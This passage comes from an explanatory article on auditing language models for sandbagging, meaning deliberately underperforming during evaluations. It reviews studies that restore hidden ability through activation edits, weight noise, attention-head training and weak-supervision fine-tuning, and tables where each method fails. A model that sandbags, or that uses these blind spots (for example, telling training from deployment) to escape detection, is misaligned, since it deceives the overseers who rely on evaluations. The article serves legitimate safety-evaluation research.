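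h → h + (t − h·v)v.

The experiment measured recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restored. If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 86% after the edit, its recovery is (86 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 95%.

Leaving aside one type of training, a single edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models, and the median recovery was 96%. Because the edit uses the same direction and target value for every question, it can't supply the answers, so the model must have kept the ability to find them.

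The best layer to edit was usually just after the one that added the most to the sandbagging signal. Edits in much later layers did little because the model had already settled on its answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that these models first register that they should underperform and then commit to a wrong answer.

This doesn't show whether the model had already worked out the right answer before the edit, because the later layers could have worked it out afterwards. The experiment would give the same result either way, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of sandbagging.

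Circuit breaking, the type of training set aside above, changes the model's representations across many layers whenever the password is missing. The single edit failed in all 15 models trained this way, yet Dingeto's method found the right option 90% of the time in a circuit-broken Gemma model. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that an answer can be easy to read even when a simple edit can't restore it.

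Finding v also requires examples of the model answering honestly and examples of it sandbagging. The method helps explain models that researchers already know are sandbagging, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would first need a way to get both kinds of example.

### Testing for the ability instead

An auditor can test whether a model is able to do better without determining whether it had stored an answer. In 2024, Tice and colleagues did this by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but they found that it could improve a model that was deliberately underperforming, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying ability.

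The method did less well in later tests by Taylor and colleagues, who divided each model's best score across several noise levels by its ordinary score. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't, compared with about 2 for models that had merely been told to sandbag. Taking the best of several noisy scores also tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance, so it is hard to know what ratio is suspicious.

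In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared noise with other methods. When they told Qwen3-32B to sandbag, noise raised its score on MMLU exam questions from 27% to 56%, close to the 64% from fine-tuning. On GPT-OSS-20B, noise had almost no effect, while fine-tuning raised the score from 47% to 62%.

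Noise did much worse on four Mistral models trained to sandbag. The table shows their accuracy after each method.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

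The last row shows the researchers' own method, which trains only the attention heads whose links with other heads weaken most during sandbagging. No method was best on all four models. On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, although Taylor and colleagues had found prompting unreliable and fine-tuning highly effective. An auditor should therefore try several methods and take the highest score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

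Further training also needs correct examples, which may not exist if the model is more capable than its supervisors. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned sandbagging models on a weaker model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning with the weaker supervisor's judgements as the reward. The combination restored 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's report on the study, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*.

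Neither step worked reliably alone. Reinforcement learning usually taught the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and fine-tuning wasn't enough when the supervisor was much weaker. Ryd and colleagues point out that the approach works only if the model can't tell training from ordinary use.

The methods look for different things, so they have different blind spots:

| Method | What it can detect | What else could explain a positive result |
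|---|---|---|
| Score far below chance | Knowledge used to avoid right answers | A systematic error in the test or its scoring |
| Reading the right answer from activations | An answer worked out or recognised during the test | An honest mistake, or a probe that works out the answer itself |
| Adding noise | An ability that survives the noise | Chance, or a benign model that was not doing its best |
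| Further training | An ability that remains in the weights | New learning, or a better grasp of the task's format |

Training can reveal an ability even if the model never worked out an answer during the test, so training is the better way to measure what a model can do. But a higher score after training doesn't show that the model had been underperforming deliberately. Baobab wasn't, yet it gained as much on science questions as a mild sandbagger might.
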